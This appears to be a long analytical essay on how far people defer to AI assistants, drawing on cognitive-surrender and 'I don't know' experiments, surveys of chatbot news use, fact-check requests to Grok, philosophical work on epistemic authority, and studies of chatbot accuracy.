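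But the researchers had secretly deleted an important step from each AI plan, and only 15 percent of the plans written with advice included it, compared with 30 percent of those written without. People who chose to take advice may have been worse planners, so the second experiment randomly assigned which of its 300 participants received it. This time the AI plans were missing three steps. People with advice included 18 percent of those steps, and people without it included 25 percent. This looks like an error of omission, in which people judged the plan in front of them without considering what might be missing.

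Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice increased people's confidence both in the AI and in themselves. The evidence for the first effect is solid, but the second is more doubtful. In the second experiment, people who received advice ended up, on average, no more confident in their own planning than people who did not. Among those who received advice, confidence rose slightly in people who had started out unsure and fell slightly in people who had started out sure, but this pattern only just reached statistical significance. The advice also had no detectable effect on participants' confidence before a later event that they planned alone.

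### Shaw and Nave's experiments on cognitive surrender

Many psychologists divide thinking into fast intuition, called System 1, and slow deliberation, called System 2. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) adds a System 3 for reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. Its Tri-System Theory distinguishes cognitive offloading, in which a person keeps thinking and treats the AI's output as an aid, from cognitive surrender, in which the person adopts the output with minimal scrutiny and stops deliberating.

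Shaw and Nave tested the theory with seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The correct answer is 5 cents. The three preregistered experiments covered 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, including a small online sample.

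Participants with access to AI saw a chatbot based on GPT-4o beside each puzzle and could use it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification. In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those without a chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0 percent when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5 percent when it was set to give the wrong one. Accuracy rose by 25 points or fell by 14 (15 in the paper's abstract). People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

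The last figure can make the chatbot seem more harmful than it was. People often ignored the chatbot, so they followed its wrong answer on only about 42 percent of the puzzles where it had one (0.528 × 0.798). Many would have got those puzzles wrong anyway, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that tends to come to mind first. If the whole 14-point loss came from these cases, about a third of the wrong answers people followed replaced a right one.

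Shaw and Nave count it as surrender when a person followed the chatbot's wrong answer, and as offloading when the person rejected it and answered correctly. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, 73 percent of cases were surrender and 20 percent were offloading. In the other 7 percent, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. This classification is based only on people's answers, so it doesn't capture how much they thought. Someone who worked on the bat and ball problem for a minute, arrived at 10 cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as surrendering, and so would someone who studied the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing. The experiments directly measure overreliance, which Shaw and Nave interpret as surrender.

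Correct answers don't prove that people deliberated, either. De Neys (2022) argues in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that intuition can often produce the answers that theories of fast and slow thinking attribute to deliberation. Tri-System Theory builds on those theories, so it has the same problem.

Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for those without it. Their accuracy, averaged over the puzzles the chatbot got right and those it got wrong, was only about 5 points higher. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident, which makes sense because nobody had told them which answers were wrong.

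### Time limits, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. The results don't show that the time limit made people rely on the chatbot more, though accounts of the paper disagree about this. People with the limit consulted the chatbot on 50 percent of puzzles, compared with 54 percent for those without it. They followed 72 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 75 percent, and 67 percent of its right answers, compared with 80 percent. Some of them may have had too little time to type a question and read the reply.

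The confusion probably comes from an analysis that combines the three experiments. In it, time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender (odds ratio 3.19, 95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88), but these are the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it. Under the time limit, people corrected about 6 percent of wrong answers, down from 18, and rejected about 14 percent without finding the right answer, up from 6. They followed 80 percent, only about 4 points more than without the limit. Mostly, people in a hurry had trouble solving the puzzle after rejecting the chatbot's answer.

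When the chatbot had the right answer, participants with a time limit who consulted it at least twice solved 71 percent of the puzzles, whereas people working alone without a time limit solved 47 percent.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave about half of the participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the other group, and followed slightly more of its right ones. They had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than more suspicious of every answer. Because payment and feedback came together, the experiment can't show which of them helped. If payment helped, that would fit the earlier model of when checking is worth the effort, but people who ask a chatbot about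 the news almost never get immediate feedback.

The rewarded group still did much worse when the chatbot was wrong. Each participant also attempted one puzzle without the chatbot, and the rewarded group got 64 percent of these right, compared with 46 percent of the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer. The other group got 42 and 31 percent right. Wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the rewarded group and about 12 in the other. The drop was probably larger in the rewarded group because its members would have solved more of the puzzles themselves. Overall, the rewarded group did about as well with this half-reliable chatbot (63 percent) as without it.

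### Who surrendered most

Trust in AI was the best predictor of surrender. In the combined data, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a three-question trust scale had about 4.4 times the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it. People who scored one standard deviation higher on need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, had 54% lower odds of surrendering, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute intelligence test had 63% lower odds.

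However, participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles. Using a chatbot that seemed to work may have raised their trust, as receiving advice did in the event-planning experiments, so their trust could partly be a result of following the chatbot. The results for the other two traits were also uneven. In the time-limit experiment, neither clearly predicted whether people who consulted the chatbot would follow it, and frequent users scored no lower on the intelligence test than people who seldom used it.

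### Experiments on saying "I don't know"

Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro measured whether people would rather give no answer than a doubtful one, which Shaw and Nave did not. Their paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants saw six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always answered the questions incorrectly.

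In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6 percent. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had recorded earlier. This time, people declined 44 percent of the questions without AI and 3 percent with it.

The three later experiments also tested the effect of stakes. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much like an AI summary above search results.

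| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (automatic advice), no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 (automatic advice), stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

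People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI's errors must have replaced some answers that people would have got right, as well as some "I don't know" responses. In Study 2, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without stakes, the average rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it.

Stakes made people somewhat more careful. In Studies 2 and 3, where advice was optional, people asked for it less often when there were stakes. In Study 3, for example, they asked on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3. Among people with access to AI, stakes increased the number of correct answers in all three experiments, and in Studies 3 and 4 they also increased how often people declined to answer by 6 points. But people with AI still declined far less often than people without it, and in Study 2 stakes hardly changed how often they declined or how confident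 they were in AI-assisted answers. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining, but they found no sign of this.

In Study 3, people with stakes but no AI got about 32 percent of the questions wrong and 27 percent right, so they would lose about 3 cents on average over the six questions. People with AI got 76 percent wrong and 16 percent right, for an average loss of about 36 cents.

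Under this payment rule, answering pays whenever one is more likely to be right than wrong. People in Study 2 who had both stakes and access to AI put their confidence at 73.5 on average, so they had good reason to answer given what they believed. Their mistake was to believe the AI. Someone can be willing to say "I don't know" but see no reason to when they think their adviser is right three times out of four. The experiments may therefore be better evidence of misplaced confidence in AI than of a reluctance to admit ignorance.

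That confidence was understandable. Participants never learned which model they were using, and other models do better on these questions. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same questions in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Participants used to such assistants could reasonably have expected a good answer. If an assistant is usually right, fewer "I don't know" answers might be an improvement, but the researchers did not test this.

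### From puzzles and films to public questions

No direct replication of Shaw and Nave's experiments, or formal reply to them, appears to have been published by December 2026. The closest follow-up is the film experiments, in which another team used a different task and a different model. Again, people whose AI was wrong became less accurate and more confident, so the basic result is unlikely to be peculiar to reasoning puzzles.

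It is less clear whether the result is specific to AI, because neither team gave anyone the same wrong answers from a person, an encyclopedia or a search page. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. But experiments of that kind usually have people commit to an estimate before they see the advice, which gives them something to defend. Participants in the film experiments did not have to commit to an answer first. Perhaps they would have adopted any confident answer shown beside the question almost as readily, especially since the researchers had put it there.

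Both teams also made their AI much less accurate than a good assistant would be. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice, and their own figures show how quickly accuracy changes the outcome. In their first experiment, people gained 25.2 points when the chatbot was right and lost 14.3 when it was wrong. If its accuracy is p, and people use it in the same way, the average effect is

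25.2p − 14.3(1 − p).

This is positive whenever p is above about 0.36. With a chatbot that was right 90 percent of the time, people would solve about 21 percentage points more of the puzzles than they would alone, even though they would follow most of the wrong answers it gave when they asked. The experiments establish that people are bad at catching an assistant's errors, but how much harm this does depends on how many errors the assistant makes.

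Contested public questions differ from puzzles in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effect. Few people care about the colour of a cartoon turtle, but someone who asks about immigration or a war often has an opinion, a political side and other sources she already trusts. She may resist an answer that goes against her views, but she may accept a supportive answer with even less scrutiny than she would give the answer to a puzzle. Some evidence suggests that AI advice has influence where no answer is plainly right. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research in which inconsistent AI advice changed people's moral judgments.

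Neither set of experiments measured exhaustion, and seven puzzles or six film questions were unlikely to tire anyone. The researchers also gave participants only one assistant. The experiments therefore tested whether people accept an answer they are given, but not whether they would seek a second one. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up the films elsewhere.

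## How many people treat an AI assistant as their main source

Outside experiments like these, people can also consult search engines, newspapers, relatives and other chatbots. Surveys give some idea of how often they choose a chatbot, but most are about news, and none directly measures whether people rely on one chatbot alone.

The largest survey is the one behind the 2026 Digital News Report. The Reuters Institute's chapter on it, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent in a year, but only 1 percent of people called AI their main source of news. So roughly nine in ten weekly users have another main source. Even the remaining tenth may not rely on a chatbot alone to decide what to believe, since someone whose main source is ChatGPT may still watch the evening news.

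Use varies a good deal by country. In the Reuters Institute's podcast *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 4* (2026), the report's co-author Amy Ross Arguedas put it at 14 percent in South Korea and 4 percent in the United Kingdom, the lowest anywhere, and described growth in the United States as stagnant. A later survey did find growth there. In *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, Haner (2026) reports that 15 percent of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9 percent in 2025. But only 1 percent preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news, barely more than the just under 1 percent that Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reported for 2025.

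### Trust without use, and use without trust

Across the Digital News Report's markets, 20 percent of people trust news from AI chatbots, with 44 percent of users and 17 percent of non-users doing so. The Reuters Institute found that countries with more trust in chatbots tend to have more users, and that the correlation between trust and use is much stronger for chatbots than for social media. It attributes the difference to people coming across news on social media by accident, whereas they have to decide to ask a chatbot.

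Trust may lead people to use chatbots, but use may also lead to trust, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Trust and use are also only loosely linked, which the averages don't show. Of 100 typical respondents, about 10 use chatbots for news. Four of those 10 trust chatbots for news, as do about 15 of the 90 who don't use them. Most people who trust chatbots for news therefore don't get news from them, and more than half of the users rely on them to some extent without saying that they trust them.

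Haner reports that 57 percent of Americans who ever get news from chatbots at least sometimes see information there that they consider inaccurate. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, only 24 percent of such users found it easy to tell what was true. Neither figure measures actual errors, since users may call an answer inaccurate just because they dislike it. Still, these users don't seem to have found an authority that spares them from judging for themselves.

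### The heaviest users follow the news closely

People who follow the news closely are more likely to use chatbots for it, whereas we might expect use to be highest among people who have pulled back from the news if exhausted people were leading the move to chatbots. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18 percent use chatbots for news each week, compared with 7 percent of people who get news once a day. The gap is similar between people who are extremely interested in news (19 percent) and those who are not very interested (7 percent). Use is also above average on the far left and far right, which the Reuters Institute attributes to stronger interest in news at both ends. Ross Arguedas thinks the link with interest makes sense because opening a chatbot and typing a question takes effort.

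This is fairly good evidence against the idea that exhausted people give up on the news and ask a chatbot instead. It is weaker evidence against the idea that people exhausted by following the news use a chatbot to make sense of it, because how often people read the news doesn't measure how tired they are. Someone who reads conflicting reports all day is more likely to be exhausted, in Satta's sense, than someone who glances at the headlines, and may well ask a chatbot to sort out the conflicts. Comparing chatbot use between people who feel worn out by the news and people who don't would help. The institute may already have much of the data, since its surveys have covered both subjects.

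The youngest respondents are over three times as likely as the oldest to use chatbots for news (17 percent versus 5 percent), but young people are usually the first to adopt any new technology. Some of their apparent preference for a machine's judgment may therefore be an interest in new apps.

### What people ask for

Among people who use chatbots for news, the most common use is asking follow-up questions about a story, reported by 42 percent. 35 percent ask for the latest news, 34 percent ask for a summary, and 30 percent want the news made easier to understand. Asking a follow-up question suggests that the person has already seen the story, perhaps elsewhere.

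Another 33 percent ask a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. This use bears most directly on judgment, because the user relies on the chatbot to weigh sources as well as read them. It ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People in these places may well lack an authority that everyone accepts, as in Satta's epistemic chaos.

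A person who asks a chatbot whether an outlet is reliable still cares about sources. She may be checking an article she found elsewhere, in which case the chatbot adds a second opinion. If the same chatbot gave her the story, she is asking it to assess a source it selected. The survey doesn't distinguish between these cases. The group is small either way, since a third of the 10 percent who use chatbots for news is about 3 percent of everyone.

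People's motives are similarly mixed. The most common is wanting more depth or explanation (42 percent), followed by speed (39 percent), which doesn't necessarily reflect tiredness. About a third (35 percent) want the chatbot to compile stories from different outlets, apparently to see more sources with less work. The motive closest to sole reliance, chosen by 24 percent of these users, is that a chatbot is "the first place they go for most things". This group makes up between 2 and 3 percent of all respondents, and they may still go on to other sources.

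Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports a 2025 Pew poll in which 1 percent of Americans said they turn first to a chatbot for information about a breaking news event. Thirty-six percent go first to their preferred news organisation, 28 percent to a search engine and 19 percent to social media.

### The misread 4 percent

One figure from the Digital News Report has been widely misreported. The marketing news site PPC Land, for example, wrote that the institute had surveyed chatbot users in 27 markets and that only 4 percent of them always or often clicked through to the sources. If that were right, almost all users would usually be accepting answers without opening the sources.

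The 4 percent is a share of all respondents, including the roughly nine in ten who don't use chatbots for news and so could not have clicked. Among chatbot news users the figure is 42 percent, according to Press Gazette, ranging from 26 percent in Denmark to 56 percent in South Korea. The two figures are consistent because about 9 percent of people in those 27 markets use chatbots for news, and 42 percent of 9 percent is just under 4 percent.

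The same mistake makes the comparison with search engines (19 percent) and social media (17 percent) misleading. Those figures are also shares of everyone, and far more people get news from search and social media than from chatbots, so the gap mostly reflects audience size.

Users who click through from chatbots often seem to be checking the news. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 44 percent of them click to verify the news and 43 percent to find out about the source. Both motives are more common among them than among users of search or social media. Users can also check without clicking. For example, someone who has already read about a summit in two newspapers has less need to open the chatbot's links.

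Even with the corrected figure, 58 percent of people who get news from chatbots don't say they regularly click through to the sources. They make up about 5 percent of all respondents, and some of them probably accept the chatbot's answer without checking further.

### How far to believe what people report

These figures are self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that its respondents may misremember their clicks or give the answer that makes them look diligent. The second problem probably inflates the 42 percent figure, because few people want to admit that they never check.

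Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2025, 25 percent of Americans told Pew that they got news from chatbots at least rarely. In February 2026, when Pew listed news as one of several possible uses of chatbots, 13 percent said they ever used them for it. In August 2026, when Pew asked the earlier question again, the figure was 35 percent. The share of Americans getting news from chatbots surely didn't halve and then nearly triple within about a year. Small differences between surveys are therefore uninformative, though it is still useful to track answers to the same question over time.

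Behavioural records avoid these problems, though they have their own. In 2025 Pew published an analysis of browsing by 900 American adults who had agreed to let it track them. When a Google results page carried an AI summary, they clicked on a link inside the summary in about 1 percent of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8 percent, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary. Summaries tend to appear for different searches, often full questions, so they may not have caused the whole difference. People also have no reason to open a source for some simple questions, such as how long to boil an egg. But 1 percent is low enough to cast some doubt on the self-reported 42 percent, even though that figure concerns a different product.

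Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026) cites a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which users sought information or advice in 49 percent of messages, making this the largest use of ChatGPT or close to it. Conversation records don't show how many of these users then asked somebody else.

### Health, search and everyday questions

Figures for news may not reflect how people use chatbots for other subjects. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults, in which 42 percent used chatbots to search for information and 20 percent to get medical advice. Getting medical advice was more common than getting news, and a mistaken medical answer can do more damage. The survey doesn't show how many of these people also spoke to a doctor. The 20 percent would include both people who asked about a rash before an appointment and people who asked in order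 to avoid one.

AI summaries in search reach more people than chatbots do. Sixty percent of Americans said they read them, compared with 49 percent who used chatbots at all, and another 10 percent weren't sure whether they had. The Digital News Report's chatbot figures exclude these summaries, so its weekly 10 percent includes people who chose to ask an AI about the news but not those who typed a question into Google and read the summary at the top. These people don't need any particular trust in AI and may barely notice they are using it. In the film experiments, advice that appeared automatically had much the same effect as advice people asked for.

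### Asking Grok to settle it

When X users tag Grok under a post, their requests are public, so researchers can count them without a survey. Renault, Mosleh and Rand's *@Grok Is This True?* (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity, another assistant that replies on X, between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots.

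In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) used a language model to sort 169,137 requests in many languages from March to May 2025. They classed 17.8 percent as attempts to verify something and 36.6 percent as general requests for information. The rest included jokes, debates and image requests. They found that 76.8 percent of users had invoked Grok just once, and described its adoption as "widespread but shallow".

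The second half of that description is doubtful. Bobek and colleagues used a sample of Grok's replies, probably a small one. If 1.67 million fact-checks were 7.6 percent of interactions, there were about 22 million interactions over the longer period that Renault and colleagues studied. A person who asked Grok twenty times that spring could easily appear in the sample only once. The data show that very many people have tried asking Grok, but they don't rule out a core of users who ask it about everything.

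Not every request is a sincere question. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of the posts that people ask Grok to verify, notes that some users tag the bot to mock the post's author. These users have already made up their minds and want Grok to take their side.

### One assistant or several

Pew's figures for individual brands set a minimum for how many people use more than one chatbot. Forty-four percent of American adults use ChatGPT and 24 percent use Gemini, but only 49 percent use any chatbot. The two groups must therefore overlap by at least

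44 + 24 − 49 = 19 percentage points.

The 19 percent of adults counted as using more than one chatbot make up nearly two in five chatbot users, but the true share is probably higher. The usage figures for all seven brands in the survey add up to 116 percent of adults, or about 2.4 chatbots per user. If only 19 percent of adults used more than one, they would have to use four or five each on average.

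People who use several chatbots don't necessarily compare their answers, however. Someone may, like one of the CNTI interviewees, use Copilot at work because her employer pays for it and ChatGPT at home, and never put the same question to both. People also choose assistants for political reasons. Renault and colleagues found that users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. A Republican who only asks Grok and a Democrat who only asks Perplexity rely on different arbiters.

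The American figures can be arranged from casual contact to something nearer reliance:

| What American adults report | Survey date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read AI summaries in search results | February 2026 | 60% |
| Use chatbots | February 2026 | 49% |
| Use chatbots daily | February 2026 | 24% |
| Get news from chatbots at least sometimes | August 2026 | 15% |
| Prefer chatbots for news | August 2026 | 1% |
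| Turn first to a chatbot for breaking news | 2025 | 1% |

Many people now use AI frequently, but few rely on it alone for news. Someone who got all their news from a chatbot would presumably name it as their preferred source, so the share of people who get all their news this way is unlikely to be much above 1 percent.

Far more people could be relying on an AI assistant alone for a single question, and these surveys would miss them. A man who reads two newspapers every morning might ask ChatGPT whether a supplement is safe, accept the answer and never think about it again. ChatGPT would be his only source for that question, but he would truthfully tell a pollster that newspapers are his main source. To measure this, researchers would have to follow individual questions from when someone first thinks of them until that person considers them settled.

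### Narayanan's forecast

The present figures could rise steeply. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, thinks many people could come to treat chatbots as a "truth oracle". In a keynote covered by Lichtenberg (2026) in *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'*, he said the shift was about a decade away and that "virtually all" factual questions, such as who is running for office, were headed to chatbots.

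Lichtenberg mistakenly adds that 10 percent of Americans already do this. The figure, which comes from a Pew survey by way of *The GPT Oracle*, is the share who use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and these people aren't necessarily asking a chatbot what is true.

Narayanan argues that chatbots now search the web, retrieve documents and run code, and that errors common a year earlier have become rare. He expects engineers to keep fixing the remaining errors and people to then come to trust chatbots, as they did with Wikipedia, which teachers once warned against and many people now treat as authoritative. He said his own children may never experience AI's fabrications the way adults have.

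He said he considered this neither inevitable nor necessarily good. The forecast depends on the errors continuing to shrink and on people noticing and changing their habits, and neither is certain. Fewer errors won't automatically change people's habits. In the full report on Pew's February survey, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that about seven in ten Americans who didn't use chatbots thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Wikipedia's example also only partly supports the forecast, because many people who trust it still read other things.

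Narayanan also expects contested questions to stay with journalists, since a machine can't settle them. If he is right, chatbots would mostly take over questions that don't exhaust people, such as which names are on a ballot, and leave people with the arguments that do. He acknowledged that X already fits this division poorly, because users there, mostly conservatives who distrust the established media, settle arguments by asking Grok. Politics was the most common topic in Bobek and colleagues' sample, at 38 percent of requests.

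## When deferring to an AI is reasonable

Narayanan's forecast is bad news only if people would be wrong to treat a chatbot as an authority on facts. Philosophers argued about when to take an expert's word long before chatbots existed, and some defend more deference than most people would be comfortable with.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that someone can have good reason to believe a claim without having any of the evidence for it, as long as she has good reason to think somebody else does. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. He concluded that a layperson is sometimes more rational if she refuses to think a question through for herself, which is hard to reconcile with the ideal of intellectual independence. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, accepts that a healthy intellectual life includes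 some independent thinking, but points out that it is usually not the best way to get the right answer.

### Replacing one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski goes further than Hardwig in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that if people conscientiously judge that they will do better by believing an authority than by working things out themselves, they should let the authority's view replace their own reasons rather than add it to them. They still remember their reasons but stop weighing them. Zagzebski compares this to stopping at a red light because the law requires it, without considering whether one is in a hurry. She counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in a basic sense, so a chatbot would not need a mind to be one in that sense.

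The main argument for replacement comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, and some arithmetic shows how it works. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 percent of yes-or-no questions right, a user gets 70 percent right on her own, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on

(0.9 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.7) = 0.34,

or 34 questions in 100, and the chatbot will be right on 27 of those. If she always sides with the chatbot, she gets 90 right. If she overrules it in half of their disagreements, with no knack for picking the right half, she gets 80.

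Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that the argument does not show that the user should disregard her own reasons. She would do just as well if she kept them and let the chatbot's answer outweigh them. She could do even better by overruling the chatbot only when she is nearly certain it is wrong. Suppose one question in ten is about her own job, where she is right 98 percent of the time. If she trusts herself on those questions and the chatbot on the rest, where it is right 90 percent of the time, she gets 90.8 percent right overall.

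I find the size of that gain telling, though it would be larger for someone with more expertise. -->

If she overestimates her expertise and gets only 70 percent of those questions right, she ends up with 88, so she loses more than she would have gained had her confidence been justified. The national security professionals who discounted an algorithm's advice made roughly this mistake.

Replacing one's own judgment with an AI's appeals to people who are worn out. Lackey quotes the philosopher Paulina Sliwa as saying that moral advice is useful because it lets people stop reflecting, and that further reflection can be a way of rationalising the advice away. An exhausted person who reopens a question late at night may well reason worse than she did earlier in the day.

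### Choosing an expert without being one

All of this assumes that the user knows the chatbot is a better judge than she is. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice who can't follow the subject could tell which of two disagreeing experts is better. He suggested looking at how well each expert argues, whether other experts agree, what credentials they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends a similar list to policymakers.

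Most of these tests work less well on a chatbot. Its arguments are fluent whether or not they are correct. A second chatbot may agree with it because companies train their models on much of the same text. Benchmark scores are a kind of credential, but they usually measure performance on exam questions rather than on the user's own question. The user can find out who owns the company that made the chatbot, but not what its engineers told the model to do.

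Track records are a more promising basis for deference. People who know no astronomy can see whether an eclipse arrives when an astronomer said it would, and chatbot users can similarly check its train times and recipes. But a few correct answers are weak evidence of reliability, since an assistant that is wrong one time in ten will still give ten right answers in a row about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). A good record on train times also gives users little reason to trust the assistant on trade law.

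### Borrowed answers and absurd ones

A user who gets a correct answer may still be unable to explain it. Lackey imagines an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague said so. She may know that the diagnosis is right, but she hasn't seen the test results and can't answer his questions. Christoph Jäger raises a related problem for Zagzebski in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). He argues that people often want an authority to help them understand something, and that discarding their own reasons does not help with that.

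Hila (2024) applies this worry to AI in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, arguing that language models reliably pass on information but have no reflective grounds for it, meaning that they do not grasp why it is true. The more reliable they are, the less reason users have to understand anything themselves, and if enough people stop trying to understand, fewer people can justify what everyone believes.

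The first half of this argument is a weak objection to deference, because passengers are right to believe a railway timetable, which has no reflective grounds either. Hila also allows that a person who can't assess a claim may assess the reliability of its source instead. The danger to understanding is more serious, but it depends on what the answer is for. Someone checking when the polling station closes needs only the time, but someone planning to argue about vaccines at a school meeting needs the reasons. A chatbot will give reasons if asked, which the oncologist's colleague had no time to do, but a tired user may not ask.

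*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) objects that high accuracy doesn't give an AI genuine expertise, and that people therefore have no obligation to rely on it. That may be right about the word "expertise", but a user deciding whether to believe an answer mostly needs to know how likely it is to be true.

Lackey's best-known objection concerns absurd answers. Suppose a churchgoer treats her pastor as a moral authority, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, she has no basis for recognizing that this is outrageous. Zagzebski answers that a patient whose doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour could stop regarding him as an authority. *Preemptive Authority* likewise describes an obvious falsehood as an excellent reason to dispute an expert's standing. But Lackey points out that the patient can only see that the prescription is crazy by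 comparing it with what she already knows about pills, which is the weighing Zagzebski told her to stop doing.

Lackey seems to win this exchange, and a real case involving AI supports her. In 2024, Google's AI summaries advised people to put glue on pizza so that the cheese would stick. Readers recognized the mistake because they knew about glue. Few would have noticed an equally bad answer about import duties, so background knowledge protects people only on subjects they already know something about. Lackey adds that someone who stops gathering evidence will be stranded if she later rejects her authority. A user who discovered that her assistant had misled her about economics for three years would struggle to work out which beliefs to drop.

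### How often assistants are right

Many published accuracy figures describe models that companies have since replaced. In a 2025 project led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and a major accuracy problem in 20 percent. The 45 percent figure, which got most of the headlines, includes answers with missing or misleading sources, and many of those answers could still have been true.

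NewsGuard found in August 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false news claims 35 percent of the time, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer, their equivalent of saying "I don't know", fell from 31 percent to zero. The chatbots were therefore both repeating and debunking more false claims.

Results from 2026 are more favourable, including those from the propaganda tests by NPR and NewsGuard and newer assistants' answers to the film questions. But Grok's replies about the school in Minab, also from 2026, show that breaking news remains difficult. These tests used questions chosen to be hard, so they don't measure how often assistants get ordinary news questions wrong.

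On health questions, people using an AI model can be much less accurate than the model is alone. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. Some left out important symptoms, and others overlooked the right suggestion. The paper came out in 2026, but the models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

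Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, reports a more recent but much smaller check. He asked Claude which cold medicines were suitable for someone taking one drug for diabetes and two for blood pressure, then sent the answer to an emergency physician. The physician thought it was reasonable, and better than what a layperson would piece together from web pages, but still wanted the person to follow up with a verified conversation.

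Even professionals disagree about contested claims. When Renault and colleagues compared Grok and Perplexity with human fact-checkers in 2025, the bots agreed with the fact-checkers somewhat less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Because the fact-checkers sometimes disagreed, no assistant could have matched all of them every time, and a user can't expect an assistant to settle disputes that careful humans have not.

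### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best evidence that AI can improve people's beliefs comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to that evidence over three rounds. Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop lasted for at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

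Most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards, but about a quarter no longer did, which is remarkable for a short chat with people reputed to be unreachable. Later experiments by the same group and its collaborators replicated the effect. It was about as large when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts.

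These follow-ups suggest that participants changed their minds because the AI gave them evidence, not because they deferred to it. Lackey thinks experts should work the same way, as advisers whose testimony people weigh with everything else they know. The experiments therefore support asking an AI for reasons more than they support accepting its verdicts. The participants also had to spell out their views and read detailed replies, which an exhausted person might not do.

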